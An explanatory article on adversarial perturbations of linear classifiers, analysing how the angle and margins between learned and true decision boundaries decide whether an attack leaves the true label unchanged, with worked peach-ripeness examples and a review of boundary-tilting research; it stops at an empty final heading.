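# The angle between learned and true decision boundaries, and when an adversarial perturbation leaves the true label unchanged

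## Decision boundaries, true labels and what counts as a successful attack

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Training produces this function from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier that got the original right gets the altered version wrong. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with coining the term in their work on neural networks, and note that spam-filtering researchers had met the same problem much earlier.

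An adversarial perturbation sometimes changes an input's true label, although most work on such attacks assumes it is too small to do so. The classifier's decision boundary is distinct from the boundary between the true labels, so a perturbation aimed across the first may or may not cross the second. When both boundaries are flat, the outcome depends on the angle between them and the input's distance from each. If they are nearly perpendicular, an attacker can repeatedly fool the model while almost never changing the true label.

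### A classifier with two features

Suppose a machine sorts peaches into ripe and unripe using two measurements, softness x₁ and redness x₂, each scaled so that zero is the average. Its classifier computes a score, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and outputs "ripe" when the score is positive and "unripe" otherwise. Any linear classifier has a score f(x) = w·x + b, where the weight vector w holds one number per feature and b is a constant (here w = (3, 4) and b = 0). The *learned boundary* is the set of inputs at which the output switches, here the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

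The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is the boundary's *normal vector* and gives the direction of the shortest way across. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary as −f(x)w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The perturbation's length is |f(x)|/‖w‖, which for a correctly classified point is the *learned margin*, m. A peach at (1, 0.5) has a score of 5, and w has length 5, so the peach is at distance 1 from the boundary. The shortest move to the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which ends at (0.4, −0.3), where the score is zero. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the output. A move like this, straight toward the learned boundary and chosen without regard to anything else, is the *steepest attack*.

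Suppose ripeness actually depends on softness alone, so a peach is ripe when x₁ is above zero. This is the true labelling rule, c(x). Its *true boundary* is the vertical line x₁ = 0, with normal vector (1, 0), and the peach at (1, 0.5) has a *true margin*, m*, of 1. The *boundary angle*, θ, is the angle between the normal vectors of the learned and true boundaries. Here its cosine is 0.6, so θ is about 53°. The boundaries are parallel at 0° and orthogonal at 90°, where a step straight toward one brings the point no closer to the other. The steepest attack on this peach reaches the learned boundary with softness still at 0.4, well short of the true boundary.

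### Where the true labels come from

In theoretical work, the researcher specifies the labelling rule. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, use a ground-truth function that gives every input exactly one label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, allow for noise by using a true rule with its own score, which determines the probability of each label.

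No formula gives the true label of a photograph, so researchers rely on human judgement. Werpachowski and colleagues show a picture of a weighing machine that the image network VGG16 classifies correctly. After a small horizontal and vertical shift, the network labels it a toaster, though any human observer would still label it a weighing machine.

Using human judgement to define the true label is awkward, however. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, mention altered images so confusing that a hurried viewer might reasonably answer "I do not know", so the true boundary is unclear in the region where an attacker operates. Also, the labels in an image benchmark were given to the original pictures, and usually no one has looked at the perturbed copies.

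### How small is small

A perturbation is a vector δ that the attacker adds to the input x, giving a new point x′ = x + δ. The attacker may use any δ whose size is at most ε, the *radius*. The norm determines how size is measured. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single feature. For strings of bits, researchers usually count the flipped bits (the Hamming distance). A radius means little unless its norm is stated. For example, the peach at (1, 0.5) is at Euclidean distance 1 from the learned boundary, but under the maximum norm an attacker can reach the boundary with a radius of only about 0.71, by lowering both softness and redness by that amount.

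The usual assumption is that no perturbation within the radius ε changes the true label. Vilucchio and colleagues say this assumption underlies most practical work on robustness in computer vision. Werpachowski and colleagues call it foundational and point out that it is a margin condition on the data, requiring almost every input to have a true margin larger than ε. Keeping perturbations small does not guarantee this. The condition can hold for a dataset at one radius and fail at a larger one, and viewers shown perturbed images have sometimes reported a different class.

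Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, built a two-feature dataset in which perturbations can change the true label only beyond a known size. The inputs fill two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the true boundary, x₁ = 0, is at distance 1 from the near edge of each. The more likely class in each square has probability 0.7, so no classifier can get its error below 0.3. The researchers drew 100,000 training points and trained linear classifiers to minimise a weighted combination of ordinary error and error under attack, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Ordinary error stayed at 0.3 for perturbation radii up to 1. Beyond 1, it could rise if the attack term had a large enough weight, because training then penalised the model for changing its output where the true label also changes.

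### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can succeed on an input drawn at random. Everything turns on what success means. Let h(x) be the label that the model outputs. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what each compares with h(x′), the output at the perturbed point:

- Prediction change: Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]
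- Corrupted instance: Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- Error region: Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

The formulas differ by a symbol or two, and the peach example shows how much those differences matter. The peach at (1, 0.5) is ripe, and the model classifies it as ripe. We allow the attacker a Euclidean radius of 1.5 and consider three perturbations of this peach.

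| Perturbation | New point | Model's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.66, −0.88), across the learned boundary only | (0.34, −0.38) | unripe | ripe | success | success | success |
| (−1.2, −0.9), across both boundaries | (−0.2, −0.4) | unripe | unripe | success | success | failure |
| (−1.2, +0.9), across the true boundary only | (−0.2, 1.4) | ripe | unripe | failure | failure | success |

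Whether the perturbation that crosses both boundaries counts as a successful attack depends on the definition. It succeeds under prediction change and corrupted instance, because the model's output has changed and no longer matches the original label. But it fails under the error-region definition, because a peach with softness −0.2 is unripe and the model outputs "unripe". The perturbation that crosses only the true boundary succeeds only under the error-region definition, because the model's score stays at exactly 5 while its output becomes false.

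According to Diochnos and colleagues, the definitions agree when the model labels the original input correctly and the true label is constant within the radius. With the second condition alone, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree. If the true label can change within the radius, these two can differ completely, even when h and c are the same function. Error-region risk is then zero at every radius, since no perturbed point can be a mistake, but corrupted-instance risk can be as high as 1. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with parity functions, where the label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so even the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 when an attacker can flip one bit.

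Prediction change can also overstate robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "true" when every bit on some list is 1, with random bit strings as inputs. Under prediction change, the average number of flips an attacker needs is about half the length of the learned list. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the length of the shorter of the learned and true lists. If the learned list has 20 bits and the true list has 2, the model's robustness is about ten flips under prediction change, but at most three are enough to produce a mistake. The attacker sets the two bits on the true list to 1, which makes the correct answer "true", and the model still outputs "false" because at least one of the other eighteen bits on its list is almost certainly 0.

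All three definitions remain in use. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) use prediction change in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, as did Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. This definition needs no true labels, so a network that always makes the same wrong prediction counts as perfectly robust, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They use corrupted instance instead, and note that the error-region version typically can't be measured because the perturbed points have no labels. Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer the error region, arguing that an attacker's power should lie in making the model's prediction differ from the true label.

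Most papers report corrupted-instance risk, largely for convenience, and call it *robust error*. Its complement is robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the radius changes the output from the original correct label. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because researchers can only run the attacks available and a stronger one may exist. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, observe that the field has never agreed on which metric truly represents robustness. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, attributes some apparently contradictory claims in the literature to the use of different definitions under one name.

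Besides being convenient, the corrupted-instance definition makes sense when an attacker changes the measurement but not the object. If the attacker tampers with the softness sensor and leaves the peach alone, the peach is as ripe as before, so the classifier should recover its original label. If the attacker alters the peach itself, the correct label is that of the altered peach. The classifier receives the same numbers in both cases. For images, the second interpretation is the natural one, since the usual question is what the altered picture shows.

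### Attacks that a reference classifier would ignore

Suggala and colleagues propose a stricter test, built around a reference classifier g that stands in for the truth. For images the reference is human vision. A perturbation δ within the radius counts as adversarial only if

- h(x) = g(x), so the model was right to begin with;
- g(x + δ) = g(x), so the reference keeps its label;
- h(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so the model does not.

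Of the three perturbations of the peach, only the one that crosses the learned boundary but not the true boundary meets this definition. An input that the model already misclassified is an ordinary error under this definition, not an adversarial one. The prediction-change definition handles such inputs oddly, since it would count a perturbation that corrects the model's mistake as a successful attack.

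The argument for the second condition starts from two nearby points with different true labels. Any accurate classifier must change its output somewhere between them, which makes it fragile under the prediction-change definition. Accuracy and robustness then seem to conflict, even though the change in output is correct. The reference condition removes this conflict, provided the reference is the most accurate classifier possible. If the reference makes mistakes, training for robustness against it pushes the model toward those mistakes.

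Suggala and colleagues require an attack to preserve the true label, while Vilucchio and colleagues require it to preserve the true score as well. The peach with softness 0.34 is still ripe, but less clearly so. A *score-preserving attack*, which Vilucchio and colleagues call "consistent", cannot change softness. It would have to change redness instead, for instance with the perturbation (0, −1.3). Fewer perturbations preserve the score than preserve the label, so the success rate of score-preserving attacks is a lower bound on that of label-preserving attacks. Standard robust error is an upper bound.

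### What "harmless" means

A *label-preserving attack* changes the model's output but not the true label, while a *label-changing perturbation* moves the input across the true boundary. Label-preserving attacks are harmless in the geometric sense, which concerns only what happens to the input and not the consequences. Mu and Lim give the standard example of a subtly altered stop sign that an autonomous vehicle reads as a speed limit. The attack is harmless in this sense because the sign still means stop, but the car may drive into the junction.

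## What one perturbation does to two flat boundaries

The peach at (1, 0.5) kept its true label because the steepest attack mostly changed its redness, which doesn't affect ripeness. The same calculation works for any two flat boundaries in any number of dimensions, using only the learned margin m, the true margin m* and the boundary angle θ.

### The two margins

Let u be the normal vector of the learned boundary and v that of the true boundary, both scaled to length 1. The learned score is u·x + b and the true score is v·x + b*, where the constants b and b* fix the position of each boundary. Take a correctly classified point. Its two scores have the same sign, and if both are negative we can reverse both normals and both constants, which leaves the angle between the normals as it was. The scores are then positive, and since the normals have length 1, they equal the point's distances from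 the boundaries:

m = u·x + b and m* = v·x + b*.

A perturbation δ adds u·δ to the first margin and v·δ to the second. Any part of δ that is perpendicular to both normals changes neither margin. Only movement within the plane containing u and v matters, so a two-dimensional drawing is enough even for a photograph with a million pixel values. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) similarly states that, to fool a linear classifier, δ must have a component pointing against the normal that is longer than the margin.

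The steepest attack of length ε is δ = −εu. Since u·u = 1 and u·v = cos θ,

- the learned margin falls from m to m − ε;
- the true margin falls from m* to m* − ε cos θ.

In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) derive the second line by splitting the learned normal into two parts. One part, of length cos θ, lies along the true normal, and the other, of length sin θ, is perpendicular to it. Only the first part moves the point toward the true boundary.

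The model's output changes once ε exceeds m. The true label survives as long as ε cos θ is less than m*. For angles below 90°, the attack therefore fools the model and preserves the true label when

m < ε < m*/cos θ.

The true boundary affects only the upper end of this window, not the lower end. As Vilucchio and colleagues note, whether an unrestricted attack can flip a linear model's prediction does not depend on the true weights.

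For the peach, both margins are 1 and cos θ is 0.6, so the window runs from 1 to about 1.67. A step of 1.5 lowers softness to 0.1, so the peach is still ripe, but a step of 2 lowers it to −0.2, which makes the peach unripe.

So stopping early can determine whether the true label changes. The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stops as soon as the output changes, which keeps its perturbation near the lower end of the window. Other attacks always use the whole radius. If the radius is 2, an attack that stops early leaves this peach ripe and one that uses the whole radius does not, although both would count as successes in a standard robustness test.

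### One point at four angles

Suppose the true boundary is the vertical axis, with normal (1, 0), and the point is at (2, 0), so its true margin is 2. Let the learned boundary also pass through the origin, at an angle θ to the true one, with normal (cos θ, sin θ). The learned margin is then 2 cos θ, and the window runs from 2 cos θ to 2/cos θ.

| θ | Step at which the model's output changes | Step at which the true label changes | True margin left when the output changes |
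|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 80° | 0.35 | 11.5 | 1.94 |
| 89° | 0.035 | 115 | 1.999 |

At 0°, the window is empty because the boundaries coincide, so any perturbation that fools the model also changes the true label. At 45°, a step twice as long as the minimum reaches the true boundary, so the attacker has to avoid overshooting. At 89°, the step can be more than 3,000 times the minimum without changing the true label.

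As θ grows, the upper end of the window rises because the attack points less and less toward the true boundary. The lower end falls because the learned boundary swings toward this particular point, which sits on the horizontal axis. A different point could keep its learned margin. With m held at 1 and m* at 2, the windows would be 1 to 2, 1 to 2.83, 1 to 11.5 and 1 to 115. The larger angle therefore allows a larger perturbation before the true label changes, while the smaller learned margin reduces the perturbation needed to change the learned label.

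*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses a similar arrangement in which every data point lies on the line along the true boundary's normal. The model classifies all of the data correctly as long as its boundary tilts less than 90 degrees from the true boundary.

### Right angles, obtuse angles and offsets

At exactly 90°, the learned normal is (0, 1) and the point (2, 0) would lie on the learned boundary, so we use (2, 1) instead. Its margins are m = 1 and m* = 2. A steepest attack of length ε moves the point parallel to the true boundary, to (2, 1 − ε), so the true margin stays at 2 for any ε. The attack is therefore also score-preserving, even if the attacker doesn't aim for that.

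If the point instead moves straight across the true boundary, from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), its true label changes but its learned score stays at 1. So a model whose boundary is orthogonal to the true one can miss a change in the true label, as well as change its output when the true label stays the same.

The angle θ can exceed 90° because it is measured between normals that each point toward the positive class, and a badly trained model's normal can point partly the wrong way. The cosine is then negative, and the true margin grows during the attack. Suppose θ is 120°, the learned normal is (−0.5, 0.87), and the point is (2, 2). The learned margin is about 0.73 and the true margin is 2. A steepest attack of length 1 moves the point to about (2.5, 1.13), where the model's output is negative even though the point is now further inside the positive class, with a true margin of 2.5. The window has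 no upper end in this case, or at 90°.

The boundaries need not pass through the origin. Their offsets, b and b*, affect the result only through the margins, but the effect can be large. Suppose both normals are (1, 0), so θ is 0°, with the true boundary at x₁ = 0 and the learned boundary at x₁ = 1. A point at (3, 0) has margins m = 2 and m* = 3. A step of 2.5 takes it to (0.5, 0), between the two boundaries, where the model is wrong and the true label is unchanged. Label-preserving attacks are therefore possible even with perfectly aligned normals if the offsets differ. A point at (−1, 0) has a learned margin of 2 and a true margin of 1, so an attack on it changes the true label before it changes the model's prediction.

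### Both margins matter

Some step length works whenever the window is not empty, which means whenever

m cos θ < m*.

If the true margin is larger than the learned margin, the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged at every angle. If the two are equal, any angle above 0° is enough. If the learned margin is larger, the angle must exceed a threshold, which is 60° when the learned margin is twice the true margin and about 84° when it is ten times as large.

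The same pair of boundaries can therefore affect two points differently. If θ is 80°, a point with both margins equal to 1 has a window from 1 to 5.8. A point with a learned margin of 3 and a true margin of 0.4 has no window, because the steepest attack crosses the true boundary at 2.3 and the learned boundary only at 3. Between those lengths, the model still gives its original answer, which is now wrong. Beyond 3, the model is correct again.

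When the two boundaries are nearly orthogonal, such cases are rare unless many points lie very close to the true boundary. At 89°, a steepest attack of length 1 changes the true label only for points whose true margin is below about 0.017. How often that happens depends on the data as well as the angle.

### The textbook condition

Petersen and Zech prove a theorem about the same situation. Their trained classifier outputs the sign of w·x and their ground-truth classifier outputs the sign of w̄·x, so both boundaries pass through the origin. Like Suggala and colleagues, they count only attacks that preserve the true label. The theorem concerns a steepest attack that goes slightly past the learned boundary. Writing s for its length, the condition for success is

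|w̄·x|/‖w̄‖ > s · |w·w̄|/(‖w‖‖w̄‖).

The left side is the true margin and the fraction on the right is |cos θ|, so the condition is m* > s |cos θ|. For angles up to 90°, this is the upper end of the window. Petersen and Zech draw the same two conclusions: an adversarial example always exists when the true margin exceeds the learned one, and one can exist even when the learned margin is larger if the classifiers are poorly aligned.

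The theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary in two ways. First, the absolute value treats an obtuse angle as if it were acute. With θ = 120°, m = 1 and m* = 0.3, the condition fails for every step long enough to fool the model, yet a step of 1.1 fools the model and raises the true margin to 0.85. Second, the theorem requires s to be less than twice the learned margin, although the proof never uses this limit. For the point at (2, 0) and an angle of 89°, the theorem covers only steps between 0.035 and 0.07, although the true label stays the same for steps up to 115.

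Petersen and Zech then extend the result to boundaries with offsets, but the extension is false as printed in the April 2025 version. For a one-dimensional counterexample, let the trained classifier output the sign of x + 1 and the true classifier the sign of x − 1, and start at x = 3. The learned margin is 4 and the true margin is 2, so any attack strong enough to fool the model also changes the true label, yet the printed condition is satisfied. The suggested proof appends each offset to its weight vector, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal even though the two boundaries are parallel. An attacker can change only x, not the appended coordinate, so the angle between these longer vectors is the wrong one to use. The inequality m* > s cos θ avoids the problem because it includes the offsets in the margins and uses the angle between the original normals.

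### Under the maximum norm

So far, we have measured perturbations by their Euclidean length. Under the maximum norm, changing every feature by ε counts as no larger a perturbation than changing one feature by ε. The steepest attack therefore moves each feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the learned score: δ = −ε sign(u), where sign(u) replaces each positive entry of u by 1 and each negative entry by −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which applies the same step to the gradient of a neural network's training loss. For a linear model such as logistic regression, no other perturbation within the ε limit does more damage.

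The learned score falls by ε‖u‖₁, where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. The true score falls by ε v·sign(u). If m and m* still stand for the Euclidean margins, the window becomes

m/‖u‖₁ < ε < m*/(v·sign(u)),

with no upper end if v·sign(u) is zero or negative. The cosine has disappeared. What matters now is the relation between v and the signs of u, and the sizes of u's entries no longer affect the direction of the attack.

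In the 89° example, the learned normal is about (0.017, 0.9998), so the model gives almost no weight to the first feature, which alone determines the true label. A Euclidean attack moves the point almost entirely along the second feature. The sign attack moves it equally along both, because both weights are positive. The model's output changes at a radius of 0.034, much as before, but the true label now changes at a radius of 2 instead of 115.

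Even when the two normals are orthogonal, an attack on the model can change the true label. Let u be proportional to (1, 2) and v to (2, −1), whose dot product is zero. Without normalizing, the learned score is x₁ + 2x₂ and the true score is 2x₁ − x₂. At the point (2, 3), the learned score is 8 and the true score is 1. Under the maximum norm, the steepest attack on the learned score subtracts ε from both features, which lowers the learned score by 3ε and the true score by ε. The true label changes once ε passes 1, before the model's output changes at about 2.67.

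Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, give the distance to a flat boundary under a whole family of norms. One of them is the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all features. The cheapest attack under that norm puts all of the change into the feature with the largest weight. Here is the same point attacked under three norms:

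| Norm | Point at which the attack reaches the learned boundary | Radius needed | True score there (initially 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.4, −0.2) | 3.58 | 1 |
| Maximum | (−0.67, 0.33) | 2.67 | −1.67 |
| Sum | (2, −1) | 4 | 5 |

Every row has the same two boundaries, which meet at 90°. The attack does not change the true score under the Euclidean norm, reverses its sign under the maximum norm and raises it under the sum norm. As Franceschi and colleagues point out, this is because rotating the coordinate axes leaves Euclidean length unchanged but changes the other norms. Rotation also leaves angles unchanged, so the angle alone cannot determine what happens under a norm that depends on the axes.

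Under the maximum norm, an attack on the learned boundary can change the true score even when the two boundaries are orthogonal, but the change is often small. Franceschi and colleagues show that for a random direction u in d dimensions, with d large, ‖u‖₁ is about 0.8√d. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, so each unit of radius lowers the learned score by about 22. If v is also random, apart from being orthogonal to u, then v·sign(u) is typically only about 0.6 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack barely affects the true margin. But for the least favourable orthogonal v, it is about 17, or about three-quarters of the fall in the learned score. Real weights are not random, so relying on orthogonality under the maximum norm requires calculating v·sign(u) directly.

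Goodfellow and colleagues also base an argument on the growth of ‖u‖₁ with dimension. If a model has n weights of average size a, a sign attack shifts its score by εan, so many tiny changes add up to a large one when n is large. They conclude that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes this, arguing that the boundary must also be tilted and lie close to the data. For label-preserving attacks on flat boundaries, the window formula mostly supports the second view. If the learned and true boundaries coincide, the window is empty in any number of dimensions, because the attack shifts the true score just as fast as the learned one. In high dimensions a small ε can be enough to cross the learned boundary, but the attack can leave the true label unchanged only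 if the two boundaries differ in angle or offset.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the sign attack on a linear model trained on real images, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (ink), raised the error rate to 99%. They report that people can read the altered images without difficulty, though they give no count of viewers or answers. The perturbation consists of the signs of the model's weights, and it looked to them unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

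## How a misaligned boundary can still classify accurately

The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained was accurate on ordinary images despite its puzzling weights. When a learned boundary is tilted away from the true one, the model misclassifies every input that lies between the two. A badly tilted boundary can be accurate only if very few inputs lie there, which depends on how the inputs are distributed.

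### Data spread equally in all directions

Suppose both boundaries pass through the origin and the data form a round cloud centred there. In the plane containing the two normals, the boundaries are two lines that cross at the angle θ and form four wedges. The model is wrong in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of θ. Because the cloud is round, the share of points in those wedges equals their share of the full circle, 2θ out of 2π:

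error = θ/π, with θ in radians.

An orthogonal boundary therefore has an error of one half. The peach classifier, at 53°, would misclassify about 30% of such peaches, and a model needs an angle below 1.8° to get its error under 1%. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) derives the same fraction as the share of points that two boundaries classify differently. On data like these, a model whose boundary is nearly orthogonal to the true one cannot be accurate. At 89°, it misclassifies 49% of unperturbed points.

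### Data that barely vary in some directions

Real data rarely vary equally in every direction. In images of handwritten digits, pixels near the edge are almost always blank and neighbouring pixels mostly change together, so there are many directions in which the images hardly vary.

Suppose ripeness still depends on softness alone, and that softness and redness are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The learned normal is (cos θ, sin θ). Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the cloud round again, so the θ/π rule holds in the rescaled picture. But rescaling changes the angle, whose tangent is now (s₂/s₁) tan θ. The error is

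error = (1/π) arctan((s₂/s₁) tan θ).

| θ | Error if redness varies as much as softness | Error if it varies a tenth as much | Error if it varies a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 25% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 81° | 45% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 89° | 49% | 45% | 1.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If redness hardly varies, a model can give it a very large weight with almost no loss of accuracy, because redness is nearly the same for every peach and rarely affects the output. But an attacker can move redness outside its usual range. In the last column, where s₁ = 1, a peach at (1, 0) has a learned margin of only 0.017 at 89°. A change of that size is tiny compared with the variation in softness, but it is seventeen standard deviations of redness, so such a peach would almost never appear in ordinary use.

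At 90° the error is 50% at any ratio, because the model then uses only redness, which here carries no information about ripeness. In general, for centred, normally distributed data, the error is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the learned score and the true score. In a round cloud, r = cos θ, so the error is again θ/π. But if redder peaches tend to be softer, with a correlation of 0.95 between redness and softness, a model that uses only redness is wrong about 10% of peaches, even though its boundary is at 90° to the true one.

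A misaligned boundary can be accurate either because the data hardly vary along the extra direction or because that direction helps predict the label. Researchers disagree about which explains adversarial examples in real models.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin based their account on directions in which the data hardly vary. They first asked when a perturbed image should stop counting as adversarial, since a large enough perturbation can produce a real member of the other class. Their answer uses an image's reflection across the boundary. If x lies at signed distance d from a boundary with unit normal c, its mirror image x − 2dc lies equally far away on the other side, so the model gives the two opposite labels with equal confidence. They consider a classifier free of adversarial examples only if mirroring each class produces exactly the other class.

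Hardly any real pair of classes would pass this test, so they also define a graded measure. Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let i′ be the mirror image of i. If i′ lands on j, the attack has turned an average member of one class into an average member of the other, which is what a good classifier should require. If i′ is very close to i, a tiny change was enough. The *adversarial strength* is

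strength = arctan(‖j − i′‖ / ‖i − i′‖).

The strength runs from 0° to 90° and is the angle between the learned boundary and the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier. That classifier assigns each image to the class whose average is closer, so its normal points from i to j. Tanay and Griffin call the angle between this normal and the learned one the *deviation angle*, written φ here. If the learned boundary passes through the midpoint between i and j, and each is at distance a from that midpoint, then i is at distance a cos φ from the boundary and ‖i − i′‖ is 2a cos φ. The points i, i′ and j form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse 2a, so ‖j − i′‖ is 2a sin φ. Dividing ‖j − i′‖ by ‖i − i′‖ gives tan φ, so the strength is φ.

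The midpoint assumption matters because a boundary with φ = 0 that almost touches one of the averages has a strength near 90° for that class and about 27° for the other.

Next, Tanay and Griffin tilt a boundary toward a direction z in which the data have a small variance v_z. If v is the variance along the part of the normal perpendicular to z, and the data are centred and normally distributed, then tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ reclassifies this share of the points:

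(1/π) [ arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁) ].

This is the peach formula evaluated at two angles, with variances in place of standard deviations. In the example, v is 1, v_z is one millionth, and the boundary tilts from 9° to 81°. The square root is 0.001 and the tangents are 0.158 and 6.31, so the two terms, each divided by π, are 0.00005 and 0.00201. The tilt reclassifies only 0.2% of the points, although it cuts a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

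If the data don't vary along z, every score shrinks by the same factor and no point changes class at any tilt below 90°. Tanay and Griffin conclude that any boundary has a tilted counterpart that performs almost identically and has adversarial examples of arbitrary strength, provided the data contain directions of low enough variance. How low the variance must be depends on the tilt. With a variance ratio of one in a million, tilting the boundary to 89.9° would reclassify about 17% of the points.

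### The nearest-centroid boundary need not be the true one

The deviation angle φ compares the learned boundary with the nearest-centroid boundary, which depends only on the two class averages. The boundary angle θ instead compares the learned boundary with the true boundary, which may have a different orientation from the nearest-centroid boundary.

Suppose ripeness depends on softness alone, but ripe peaches also tend to be redder, so the class averages for (softness, redness) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The nearest-centroid normal is then at 45° to the true normal. A model that had learned the true rule would have an adversarial strength of 45°, even though any perturbation that changed its output would also change the true label. The nearest-centroid model has a strength of zero, but a perturbation can make it misclassify a peach without changing the true label. For example, a steepest attack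 of length 1.2 moves a peach from (1, 0.5) to about (0.15, −0.35), where it is still ripe but the model labels it unripe.

So results about φ apply to θ only where the difference between the class averages is a reasonably good indicator of what determines the label. This is true of some of Tanay and Griffin's experiments but doubtful for others.

### Experiments with linear classifiers

One experiment used two artificial classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, was trained on 5,000 images of each. It separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The steepest attack on this model fades the right half from black to grey, where a viewer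 would also be undecided, and then to white. The model had no adversarial examples, despite its 10,000 inputs, because its boundary was the true one.

Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and kept their labels. No classifier can do better than guess on those, so the lowest expected error is 2.5%. A soft-margin SVM, which can leave some training images on the wrong side of the boundary, had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. A hard-margin SVM, which has to classify every training image correctly, had a deviation angle of 87°. It had found a direction that happened to separate the noise images in the training set but was useless for new ones. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise.

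The same pattern appeared in models trained on the handwritten 3s and 7s of the MNIST dataset with seven levels of regularisation, the penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting every training point. The deviation angle was about 4° with the most regularisation and about 83° with the least. Test error was lowest at the middle setting, so some tilt helped. With less regularisation, test error rose again as training error approached zero, because the extra tilt only fitted noise. The angle rose almost steadily with each reduction in regularisation, so the most accurate model must have tilted by very roughly 45°.

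Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain why the penalty controls the angle. An SVM's loss for a training point is max(0, 1 − ‖w‖d), where d is the point's distance on the correct side of the boundary. If the penalty keeps ‖w‖ small, every point's loss falls steadily as d grows, so training maximises the average distance. For classes of equal size, that average is ½‖j − i‖ cos φ, which is largest when φ is zero. If ‖w‖ can grow large, only misclassified points matter, and training tilts the boundary whenever that corrects a few of them. The boundary tilts more for digit pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, than for easy pairs such as 0s and 1s.

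This protection depends on measuring weights in the same units as the attack. In the 2016 experiments, Tanay and Griffin also trained on digit images rescaled by two standard methods that even out the variance. Test error was 1.2% with one and 1.5% with the other, slightly better than without rescaling, but the learned boundaries deviated from the nearest-centroid boundary by about 86° and 90°, measured in the original pixels. Rescaling had magnified directions in which the images barely differ, so the penalty no longer discouraged the model from using them. In the 90° case, some of that variation was only rounding error, and a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the output. Random noise would have broken this model too, even though it classified 98.5% of ordinary digits correctly.

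### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by comparing a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier and with what they call the label boundary, the linear classifier with the lowest achievable error. If several linear classifiers tie, the label boundary is the least tilted of them.

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself. Its boundary has no tilt, but the two classes are not mirror images of each other.
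- Type 1 affects classifiers that tilt no further than the label boundary. For the best of these, the tilt buys accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further than the label boundary. A less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate, so the additional vulnerability brings no benefit.

They attribute types 0 and 1 to the limits of linear models and type 2 to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new data. Because the type 2 perturbations in their experiments resembled the faint, noisy ones that fool deep image networks, they conjecture that deep networks are also subject to type 2. The resemblance is weak evidence for this. Tanay acknowledges in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that the two-dimensional picture does not apply to deep networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to draw in one plane.

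### The dispute over linearity

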